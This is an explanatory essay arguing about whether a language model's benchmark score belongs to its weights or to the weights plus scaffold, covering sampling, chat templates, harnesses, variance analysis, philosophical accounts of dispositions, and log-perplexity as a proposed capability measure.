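# Why no language model can be evaluated without a scaffold

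## What weights are and what must be added to get an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time. To evaluate one, an assessor gives it tasks and grades its responses. The result is usually reported as a single number, such as the share of exam questions it answered correctly or the share of software faults it repaired. To get that number, the assessor must first choose, among other things, the wording around each question, the software that runs the model, the rule for picking each piece of the reply and the point at which to stop. Engineers call some or all of this the scaffold. Many evaluators now hold that a score belongs to the model and its scaffold together. On a stricter view, it makes no sense to speak of "testing the model itself".

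The dispute matters because public leaderboards, companies' safety thresholds and laws all refer to "the model". The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts one set of duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and another on providers of high-risk AI systems. If every test measures a model inside some scaffold, then its ranking, or a finding that it is too weak to be dangerous, may not hold when the scaffold changes.

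### The file and the software that runs it

Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a developer who releases a model openly releases a file of them. The file does nothing by itself. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a common format in which the file consists of a short header and raw numerical data, "with no executable content", so opening it cannot run any code.

To produce an output from the trained numbers, a computer has to combine them with an input in a particular order of operations, which engineers call the model's architecture. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents to determine how a model differs from a system built on it. It defines the model as the trained numbers plus the architecture, since the numbers alone cannot produce an output. The definition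 excludes instructions, settings and databases that a developer can change after training. Even a model defined this way needs someone to supply a program, called an inference engine, that carries out the operations on hardware.

### From text to probabilities and back

OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights it has released, uses the question "What is 2 + 2?" as a worked example. The architecture works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, digits, punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In the gpt-oss vocabulary, the digit 2 is token 17, the digit 4 is token 19 and a full stop is token 13. The sentence "2 + 2 = 4." is eight tokens, because the plus sign forms one token with the space before it, while the space after it is a separate token. Assessors have little to decide at this step, because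 the weights fit only one vocabulary and the tokenizer normally comes with them.

One pass of the token sequence through the weights yields a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The result is a table of what might come next, with a row for each token, and there is no answer in it yet. Suppose the text so far ends in "2 + 2 = " and that only three tokens have any real chance. With invented numbers, the table might look like this:

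| Next token | Temperature 1 (as the weights give it) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 96.2% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 3.4% | 25.7% |
| 22 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 14.9% |

Somebody must choose a rule for getting from the table to a token. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token every time. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has stretched or squeezed them. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives the formula. If token *i* has logit *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

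*p_i(T)* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*), for *T* > 0.

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most likely candidates and a higher one gives the less likely candidates a better chance, but neither changes their order. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, and many services treat it as greedy decoding. With the same weights and text, a grader who accepts only "4" as the next token would pass this imaginary model every time under greedy decoding, about 96% of the time at temperature 0.5, 80% at temperature 1 and 59% at temperature 2.

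The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and runs the weights again to get the next table. Each new token takes one pass, under both greedy decoding and sampling, according to the notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing. The arithmetic has no stopping point, so the software ends the process when a token that conventionally marks the end comes up or the text reaches a length limit. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a program in which users can set custom stopping rules separately from the rule for choosing tokens.

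### How a text predictor comes to answer questions

The machinery described so far only continues text. A base model, which is trained only to predict text, may well continue "What is 2 + 2?" with "What is 3 + 3?", as a school worksheet would. Lambert explains in *Lecture 12* of a course on the later stages of training that base models cannot handle a question on its own. Evaluators therefore put several solved examples, typically three to eight, before the real question, and the model continues the pattern. An assistant model has been trained further on text in the form of conversations and will answer the question directly.

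It does so by the same means. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts many openly released models, stresses that a chat model still continues one sequence of tokens. A chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages into that sequence. It wraps each message in special tokens, which stand for no ordinary text and serve only to show where a message begins and who is speaking. In the gpt-oss template, the question about 2 + 2 reaches the weights as one unbroken string made of these pieces, in this order:

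| Piece of the string | What it is |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens a message | special token 200006 |
| The word "user" | ordinary text, naming the speaker |
| Marker between the label and the content | special token 200008 |
| What is 2 + 2? | ordinary text |
| Marker that closes the message | special token 200007 |
| Marker that opens a message | special token 200006 |
| The word "assistant" | ordinary text, naming the next speaker |

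The string ends where a reply should start, so the most likely continuation is a reply. Hugging Face warns that without the final marker opening the assistant's turn, a chat model may continue the user's message instead. In OpenAI's example, the continuation is 36 tokens long, but a person using a chat product would see only the eight that make up "2 + 2 = 4." The rest include brief reasoning ("Simple arithmetic"), several more markers and a final special token at which the software should stop.

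Templates differ even between models built on the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both built on Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts a pair of instruction marks around the user's message, while Zephyr-7B's puts a role marker before each speaker's message. OpenAI cautions that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" outside its own format. An assessor can still leave the template out. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program from the research group EleutherAI, the template is a command-line option. The manual's *Chat Templates* section explains that turning it on also removes the space that the program would otherwise insert before the answer.

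The template also has a place for a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. For gpt-oss, OpenAI splits these instructions between two messages. A short system message gives the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff date, today's date and a level of reasoning effort (low, medium or high), while a second message holds whatever the developer wants to add. One of OpenAI's examples tells the model to always respond in riddles, which would not help it on an arithmetic test. If no level of effort is stated, gpt-oss uses medium, so leaving the setting out is also a choice.

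### When the task takes more than one reply

Some tasks need information or actions that generating text alone cannot provide. OpenAI's guide shows how software outside the model can supply them, using a question about the weather in San Francisco. The prompt describes a function, *get_current_weather*, that the software can run. The weights cannot look anything up, but they can produce a string that names the function, gives "San Francisco" as the location and ends with a special token that signals a call. When that token appears, the software stops generating, runs the function, adds the result (sunny, a temperature of 20) to the end of the string and runs the weights again on the full string. The next continuation may be an answer or another call.

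The software that manages this loop is the harness, and an agent is a model running inside one. Each pass starts from the string the harness assembles, so the model can't see anything the harness leaves out. OpenAI advises developers to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the string while function calls are in progress and to delete it once the model has given a final answer. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the harness's decisions include how to build the prompt, read the output, handle errors and summarise a history that has grown too long, and when to stop.

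Designers choose how much of a task the harness controls. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of control for a task in which an agent collects records from a faulty data service. At the highest level, the harness retries failed requests, fetches every page, removes duplicates and submits the result, while the model fills in a few blanks. At the middle level, the harness does the mechanical work and the model decides only whether to retry or skip after a fault. At the lowest level, the model's output determines all of these steps.

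Further training turns a base model into an assistant model by changing its weights. An assistant model and an agent, however, may have the same weights and differ only in the software around them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore describes evaluating an agent as testing "the harness and the model working together". In its guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission similarly treats an agent as an AI system that typically contains a general-purpose model.

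### The grader, the task and the configuration

The result of a run may be a sentence or a change in the world, such as a new booking in a database, and grading it takes additional steps. The pipeline in lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* first filters the raw output, for example to extract the final number, then compares it with the reference answer and averages the scores over all the questions. Without the filter, a strict comparison would mark "2 + 2 = 4." wrong because the reference answer is "4". The same program can also work without generated text, by comparing the probabilities that the weights give to several possible answers and taking the highest. This removes sampling, but something must still supply the text that comes before those answers.

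The task is the problem and the standard for counting it as solved. The grader is the procedure that applies that standard to an output. The configuration is everything else, besides the weights, that someone must set before there is an output to grade. It includes the inference software, the chat template, the system prompt, the wording around the question, the sampling settings, the harness if there is one, and the budget of tokens, steps, attempts or time.

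Published sources use these terms less consistently. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "configuration" for both the system under test and the conditions of the evaluation. EleutherAI's program treats the wording of the prompt as part of the task. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* uses "scaffold" only for the software that operates an agent, including its prompts and sampling settings. Epoch AI, a research group that runs such tests, also gives a good reason to separate the prompt's wording from the task. Every testing library uses the same questions and answer options for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, but the instructions around them differ.

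Keeping the grader separate also has a practical benefit, because an assessor who distrusts the grading can regrade the saved outputs, whereas changing the configuration normally requires a new run. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues write a score as *S(m, c, j)*, with separate terms for the model *m*, the scaffold *c* and the scorer *j*.

Model names make these distinctions even harder to see, since companies often sell weights, system prompt and safety filters as one product under one name. Sun and colleagues see signs of this in the companies' documentation. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has issued "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7.

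### A weak claim and a strong one

The thesis that no model can be evaluated without a scaffold has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a model's score varies with the configuration. The invented table above shows how it can, and few evaluators would dispute that it does. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) states the practical consequence well when it calls a model's name "an incomplete unit of comparison". The strong version is that a model has no score at all without a configuration. On that view, the question of how good a model is at arithmetic, regardless of how it is run, has no answer, and better measurement would not help.

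The first claim does not establish the second. The reading on a bathroom scale varies with the scale and with what a person is wearing, but the person still has a mass, which some readings come closer to than others. The boiling point of water varies with air pressure, but water has no underlying boiling point that is independent of pressure. Variation in scores, however large, is equally consistent with a model having a true score that measurements approximate and with it having no score apart from the conditions of measurement.

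Writers on evaluation do not always distinguish the two claims. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues maintain that a number reported without its scaffolding level "is not interpretable", which sounds like the strong claim but may mean only that readers need the label to use the number. Zhang, Xu and colleagues come closer to the strong claim. They observe that people read the same score as a property of the model, of the benchmark or of the agent, and that only the last reading is "well-defined". But they add that the other two readings would require separating effects that current reports do not separate, which leaves open the possibility that better reports could do so. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* (2026) refers to existing evaluations that test "models without a harness". Such tests exist if a harness means tools and a control loop, but they are not counterexamples to the strong claim,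 because they still use a prompt format and a rule for getting from probabilities to an answer.

The strong claim requires an argument about how much the weights and architecture determine by themselves. For any sequence of tokens, they determine the probability of each possible next token, apart from small differences caused by hardware and software.

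## Whether a score can belong to the weights alone

Those probabilities are not yet a score, which also depends on the configuration and the tasks. If *W* stands for the weights, *c* for the configuration and *D* for the tasks, with the grader held fixed, a score has the form

*S*(*W*, *c*, *D*).

Where the configuration draws tokens at random, *S* is the average over many runs. The case for the strong claim then takes five steps:

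1. The weights determine a table of probabilities for every sequence of tokens, and nothing else.
2. A score on *D* needs answers that a grader can mark, and only a configuration gets from the tables to such answers.
3. The same weights score differently under different configurations.
4. A score that belonged to the weights alone would therefore need a rule for removing *c* from *S*(*W*, *c*, *D*).
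5. Several such rules exist. They give different numbers, they can rank models differently, and nothing in the weights favours one rule over another.

If this argument is right, the weights have no single score on *D*. Steps 1 to 4 mostly describe the mechanics of evaluation, although perplexity, which scores the probabilities themselves, needs very little configuration. Most of the argument depends on step 5.

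Once somebody has chosen a rule for removing *c*, the resulting score depends only on the weights and the tasks. There are many such scores, and the conclusion is only that none of them is more properly the score of "the model itself" than the others.

### Four ways to remove the configuration

Assessors can remove *c* in four obvious ways. In the formulas below, *C* is the set of configurations the assessor permits and *p*(*c*) is the weight given to each.

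| Reading | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | *S*(*W*, *c*₀, *D*) | How well does the model do in this one set-up? |
| Best | max of *S*(*W*, *c*, *D*) over *c* in *C* | How well can anyone get it to do? |
| Average | Σ *p*(*c*) *S*(*W*, *c*, *D*) | How well does it do across the set-ups people use? |
| Worst | min of *S*(*W*, *c*, *D*) over *c* in *C* | How well does it do however badly someone sets it up? |

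An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Two models, A and B, take the same test under two configurations.

| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Best | Worst | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 40 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 65 |

An assessor who fixes Configuration 1 finds A ahead by 20 points, and one who fixes Configuration 2 finds B ahead by 20. B has the higher best score, and A has the higher worst score. Averaging the two configurations equally produces a tie, but unequal averaging does not. If a share *q* of users run Configuration 2, A averages 60 + 10*q* and B averages 40 + 50*q*, so B leads when *q* exceeds one half. The average therefore depends on what share of users run each configuration, which no one could find in either file.

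None of these assessors has measured badly. Longer tests and more runs would make each figure more precise, but the figures would still disagree. They differ because they were measured under different conditions, just as the boiling point of water differs with air pressure.

### Dividing the credit between model and configuration

An alternative to asking for the model's score is to ask how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, which statisticians usually measure with analysis of variance. In the example, the four scores average 65. Each model also averages 65, so the model's own contribution is zero. The configurations average 50 and 80, which is 15 below and 15 above the overall average. If only the configuration mattered, both models would score 50 in the first and 80 in the second. Each actual score differs from that prediction by 10 points. This difference is called interaction,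 meaning that the effect of the configuration depends on the model. Squaring the contributions and adding them over the four scores gives 0 for the model, 900 for the configuration and 400 for the interaction, or 0%, 69% and 31% of the 1,300 total.

The choice of model makes a 20-point difference to every user, whatever their configuration.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, nobody can divide the result between them. He was disputing the belief that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change by changing the environment. If two men lay bricks, one can count the bricks each has laid, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. The analysis of variance divides up differences from the average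 instead. Lewontin called this a local analysis, because the averages depend on which genotypes and environments happen to be in the sample, so the shares describe only that sample.

One of Lewontin's drawings has the same pattern as the table above. Two genotypes respond to rising temperature, one more steeply than the other, and their lines cross in the middle. Over the full range, neither is better on average. But in a population that lives mostly in the cold, one genotype is consistently ahead, and the same method gives a strong genetic effect and hardly any interaction.

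The same thing happens with the invented models. Suppose the assessor replaces Configuration 2 with a close variant of Configuration 1, under which A scores 62 and B scores 44. The model's share of the variance rises from 0% to 97%, even though neither model's weights have changed.

Lewontin also warned against reading a factor's share as the variation that would disappear if that factor were held constant. The four original scores have a variance of 325, and the model's share is 0%. If an organisation uses only model B, however, the variance of its scores rises to 625.

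Real studies show the effect of the sample too. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five openly released models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for the other 18%. On questions about long patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model. Dropping two of the five models from the calculation raised this ratio to 1.45, making the harness the larger influence.

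The same consideration largely reconciles two results that look contradictory, because the choice of model explains little of the variation in scores when the models tested are nearly equal. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each in a common harness and in its own maker's harness. After allowing for the difficulty of the benchmarks, they found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. Their models ranged from the very small GPT-5-nano to the strongest then on sale. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model, but only for long tasks and leading models of similar strength. In one of their examples, a test of software repair, six leading models score within 4.9 points of each other in a single harness, while moving one of those models to another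 harness changes its score by 9.5 points.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the term "model variance" for two different quantities. They first define it as the variance between models within one harness, which would be 100 for either configuration in the invented table. They then use it for the variance between the models' averages across harnesses, which would be 0.

Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, which is the full record of the outcome each genotype gives in each environment. Its counterpart here is the two-by-two table, extended to as many configurations as is practical. Such a record still doesn't show which features of a configuration matter. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples blur observed effects with measurable factors such as temperature. The problem is worse for harnesses identified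 only by name, because a name is not a measurable factor. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by building a harness with parts they could switch off one at a time. Without the part that summarises earlier steps, one model's score on browser tasks fell by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 and another's by 0.17.

Lewontin allowed one exception, which limits the strong claim. If the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, the choice of environments doesn't affect it. Likewise, if B beat A by 20 points under every permitted configuration, all four readings would put B ahead by 20. Neither model would have a score of its own, but the gap between them would not depend on the configuration. A stable ranking requires only that one model be ahead in every permitted configuration, by any margin.

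How close real models come to this has to be measured, and their ranks do sometimes reverse. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gives some evidence that the exception often nearly holds. It analyzes agent leaderboards and re-estimates the shares after removing one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time. The interaction between model and scaffold stayed small in every re-estimate, while the scaffold's own share was among the least stable. A shift that raises all models equally cancels out when they are compared under the same conditions. Lewontin would have asked how wide a range of scaffolds the leaderboards covered, because a narrow range usually hides interaction.

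### Why the best possible score is empty without limits

The best score is the closest of the four readings to what people mean by a model's ability. But it is useless if every possible configuration counts, because one harness could contain the test answers and print them. That harness would score 100 with model A, model B or a file of random numbers, so every set of weights would have the same best score. Another harness could pass each question to a stronger model and return the reply.

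Even if other programs are banned, a scaffold can still supply the answers. The prompt can contain them. The configuration can also set a separate seed, the starting point for the random draws, for each question. A model that gives the right token a one-in-a-thousand chance will produce it under some seeds, and someone with the answer key could pick those seeds.

Defining a model's score as its worst or average score over all configurations has the same weakness. The worst score is zero for every model, because some harnesses discard the model's output. An average requires deciding how much each of an unlimited number of configurations counts, and there is no natural way to decide.

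Harnesses sometimes contain answers to the test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues mention a finding that one of the agents officially supplied with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, works from solved examples, and that in the airline part those examples overlap with the test's questions.

Anyone would exclude a file of answers, but other kinds of help are harder to judge because they differ in degree. A worked example, a search tool, a checker that sends back faulty answers and a harness that retries failed requests all do part of the task for the model. Somebody has to decide how much help is too much, which is why the formulas above refer to a permitted set *C*. The rules proposed for *C* are best judged alongside the candidates for a standard configuration, but the need for any rule means that the best score depends on a choice.

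### Solubility and other hidden properties

Table salt is soluble even in a sealed jar where it will never dissolve. To test its solubility, a chemist has to choose an amount of water, a temperature and a length of time, and these choices affect how much salt dissolves. Chemists can still sensibly say that they are testing the salt itself.

The five-step argument applies to solubility in much the same way. The amount that dissolves depends on both the substance and the conditions. A chemist could fix the conditions, or take the best, average or worst result across them, and would get different figures. The best result would again be uninformative, because even chalk dissolves in unlimited water. If needing a configuration showed that capabilities do not belong to the weights, then needing water would show that solubility does not belong to salt.

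Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis, which is that an object is disposed to do something under certain conditions if it would do it if those conditions held. Three kinds of interference pose problems for this analysis, and each has a counterpart in model testing.

| Interference | Example from philosophy | Counterpart in a test |
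|---|---|---|
| Fink: the test changes the property | A device makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it | Software retrains the weights when a task arrives |
| Mask: something blocks the effect | Packing stops a fragile glass from breaking when struck | A filter removes the model's correct answers |
| Mimic: something else causes the effect | A man who hates styrofoam tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike | A harness contains the answers |

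To deal with finks, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that an object has a disposition because of some property within it that, if it lasted long enough, would combine with the conditions to cause the result. Weights fit this analysis unusually well, because running a model normally leaves its file unchanged. To deal with mimics, Lewis added that the result must come about by the direct and standard process. This rules out the harness with the answer key, since its answers do not come from the weights.

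Lewis also argued from duplicates. If a dead wire counted as live because of the device attached to it, an exact copy with no device would still be dead, and the two wires would differ in a property that ought to depend only on the wire. In the invented example, two identical copies of B's file score 40 and 90 under the two configurations. It is more natural to say that both copies have the same capability and that Configuration 1 hides some of it than to say that one copy is more capable than the other.

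Some philosophers would dispute this last step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a glass in its packing is disposed to break when struck without the packing, which is different from being disposed to break when struck, a disposition they say the packed glass lacks. On that view, an object's dispositions depend partly on its surroundings, so the two copies of B may have different dispositions.

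Cognitive scientists use a related distinction that has a better practical record. The linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker says. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines, mainly systems that classify images. The method comes from the study of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them objects instead, which required no motor control, the babies looked longer at objects that floated without support, revealing some knowledge that their poor performance had hidden.

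The method can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone concludes that one may then "feel safer" in saying that the competence is missing. Firestone is right to be cautious, because the experiment removed one obstacle and others may have remained.

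On this approach, evaluators should investigate why B scored 40 and 90 before averaging the two. Configuration 1 may obstruct B as a vocal tract that cannot form English sounds would obstruct a speaker, for instance by using a chat template that B was never trained to read. In that case, 90 is the better guide to B's competence. If Configuration 2 supplies part of the solution, 40 is the better guide. We cannot tell from *S* which of these is true, but experiments might show it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reaches a similar position from engineering. It defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items and conditions. A single failure might come from clumsy wording or a fault in reading the answer, so it counts as an observation but not yet as a diagnosis.

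### What it takes for a model to have a capability

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have developed an account of this kind for language models. They identify the model with its central function, which maps tokens to scores for the next token. They treat the tokenizer, the sampling rule and the prompt as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects a vase. On their definition, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They use "tries" for convenience, to mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, and take no position on whether models really try to do anything.

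The clause about trying is meant to exclude rigged configurations. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and the question is 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has not added the numbers. Under Harding and Sharadin's test, the output should change when the task changes, as when 24 replaces 23, and stay the same when only the wording changes, as when "plus" replaces "+". The rigged prompt fails because the model still answers 57 when the sum is 58. An assessor following their procedure puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

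This reading adds a filter to the best-case reading. The filter does more than a blanket ban on answer keys could, but it misses a subtler kind of cheating. A stronger model could work out each sum and write the result into the prompt for the tested model to copy. The copied answer would change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does, so it would pass both parts of the filter. To tell copying from adding, an assessor has to plant a wrong result and see whether the model repeats it. Harding and Sharadin allow for this, since they ask for tests in which rival explanations predict different outputs. They also accept that an assessor may sometimes have to examine the model's internal workings.

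They argue that comparing models under the same conditions isn't automatically fair, because the same prompt may hold one model back more than another. Each model should be tested under the conditions in which it does best in the setting of interest. In the invented example, B then wins 90 to 70, provided that B itself does the work under Configuration 2.

Harding and Sharadin's account is weaker for models trained to refuse harmful requests, because their mask is inside their own weights. Harding and Sharadin say that such training usually leaves the capability in place and makes attempts rarer. If the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever bring about an attempt, most people would say the ability had gone, but the definition might still count the model as having it. They mention a possible amendment that would consider only actions practically available to the model. Philosophers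 also disagree about whether any object can contain its own mask. *On Dispositional Masks* lists Clarke and Kittle among those who think it can, and Choi among those who think it cannot.

The other difficulty is where to draw the boundary of the model. Harding and Sharadin describe their choice of boundary as largely a convention, justified by its usefulness, and suggest that sufficiently elaborate scaffolding may amount to a new model. Their account attributes capabilities to the model, but someone still has to decide what the model is, what counts as doing the task and how reliably the model must do it. The account therefore gives only limited support to the view that the weights alone determine a model's capabilities, without any decision by the assessor.

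### Whether models have standard conditions

A defender of the strong claim can reply that people can call salt soluble without stating the conditions because everyone assumes water, an ordinary temperature and a bit of stirring. Capabilities have no such agreed conditions, so on this view, calling a model "capable" is incomplete until someone specifies them.

Philosophers generally accept that everyday dispositions assume standard conditions, but they have found those conditions hard to spell out. A fragile glass would break if struck, other things being equal. If "other things being equal" means only that nothing prevents the breaking, the claim is empty, because it means that the glass would break unless it didn't. A claim about a model's capability can be empty in the same way if someone defines capability as the score the model gets when nothing is holding it back, and then concludes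 that nothing is holding it back because it gets that score.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi proposes that the people who command a concept settle which conditions are ordinary. For fragility, those people are nearly everybody, and for superconductivity they are a small number of physicists. For a model's programming skill, they would presumably be the people who build and test models, who have not settled on one harness, prompt or budget. They may do so in future, because nothing about weights prevents a community from adopting a standard by convention, and such a standard would serve as well as one atmosphere of pressure does for boiling points.

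The reply does not work against dispositions defined for specific conditions. Model B is disposed to score 40 under Configuration 1 and 90 under Configuration 2. Both facts are about B's weights and hold even while the file sits unused on a disk, and neither requires treating one configuration as privileged. Similarly, a chemist's handbook lists a substance's solubility at several temperatures.

The reply is much stronger against comparisons that name no conditions. More table salt than saltpetre dissolves in ice-cold water, but far more saltpetre dissolves in boiling water. Both solubilities are real, but nobody can say which substance is more soluble without giving a temperature. Similarly, nobody can say whether model A or model B performs better without specifying the scaffold.

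A single number for each model cannot account for the scores of A and B if more ability always gives a higher score. Such a number would work like an electron's charge, which accounts for the different forces the electron feels in different places because a law connects charge and position to force. Each model would have a level of ability *a*, and each configuration would turn ability into a score by its own rule. The model with the higher *a* would then lead in every configuration, but A leads in one configuration and B in another. Each model would need at least two numbers, perhaps one for what it can work out and one for how well it copes with an unfamiliar format.

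A single number may still capture much of the difference among real models. When Shi and colleagues analysed the scores of 16 pairings of model and harness on 54 benchmarks, one common factor explained most of the variation, and the harnesses added one further dimension. This is evidence that something in the weights affects scores across many tests, but with only two harnesses per model, it is weaker evidence that the pattern would hold across a wider range of configurations.

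The charge of confusion does not hold in general, because an assessor learns something about the weights by running a model in a configuration, just as a chemist learns something about salt by putting it in water. The charge does hold against a score or ranking reported without conditions when the permitted configurations would give different answers. It is also stronger against claims that a model cannot do a task than against claims that it can. An assessor can show that a model can do a task with one configuration that leaves the work to the model, but showing that it cannot requires a case about every permitted configuration, including those that nobody has tried.

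## Measuring prediction on a fixed text

Measuring how well a model predicts a fixed text avoids most of the configuration. An assessor runs the weights over an existing text and records the probability assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. The model generates nothing, so the assessor needs no sampling rule, stopping point or harness, and a text that is not a conversation needs no chat template. This makes the score the best candidate for a measurement of the weights alone.

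### How to compute it

For a text of *N* tokens, *x*₁ to *x_N*, the formula is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ_i ln *p*(*x_i* | *x*₁, …, *x*_{i−1}).

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The assessor looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", does the same for the other tokens, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. Engineers call this average, *L*, log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or, for a base model, pretraining loss. It is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. Perplexity is exp(*L*).

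With invented probabilities, the calculation for "2 + 2 = 4." looks like this for the seven gpt-oss tokens after the first "2":

| Token | Probability given the text before it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| space and "+" | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| space | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| "2" | 0.30 | 1.204 |
| space and "=" | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| space | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| "4" | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| "." | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The last column adds up to 5.78, so *L* is 0.826 and the perplexity is 2.28. On average, this model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.28 equally likely tokens.

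This scoring rule is less arbitrary than most because pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the same quantity on a vast amount of other text. The score also corresponds to file size. A compression program can use a model's predictions to store a token of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions make the file smaller. The seven tokens above would take 8.3 bits.

### Pachocki's proposal

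In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by log-perplexity. He also wants them to agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, that none would cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own figures, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training.

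| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |

The third column is exp(−*L*), the geometric mean of the probabilities. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where this mean is about one half, but does not know what they will be.

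His argument bears on whether a score can be a property of the weights. He thinks pretraining creates a model's capabilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards successful outputs) bring out capabilities the model already has. If he is right, the configuration affects how much of that capability shows, and log-perplexity indicates how much there is.

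Pachocki concedes that log-perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different evaluation texts and train on different mixtures of data. Nobody knows the lowest value a perfect predictor could reach, since code is never fully predictable. Log-perplexity also does not correspond to any task people care about.

The arithmetic example shows how wide that last gap can be. Suppose a second model assigns "4" a probability of 0.40 and the wrong answer "5" a probability of 0.50, but assigns the full stop 0.60, compared with the first model's 0.25. Its log-perplexity is 0.800, better than the first model's 0.826, but it gets the sum wrong under greedy decoding. Log-perplexity averages over all tokens equally, although most tokens in a text have little to do with whether a problem is answered correctly.

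### What Anthropic's figures add

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The main one is that loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence sets OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart reports the figures in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

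| Model | Log-perplexity of its base model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differ in capability despite having the same loss, 0.279, on Anthropic's own evaluation text. Their index scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

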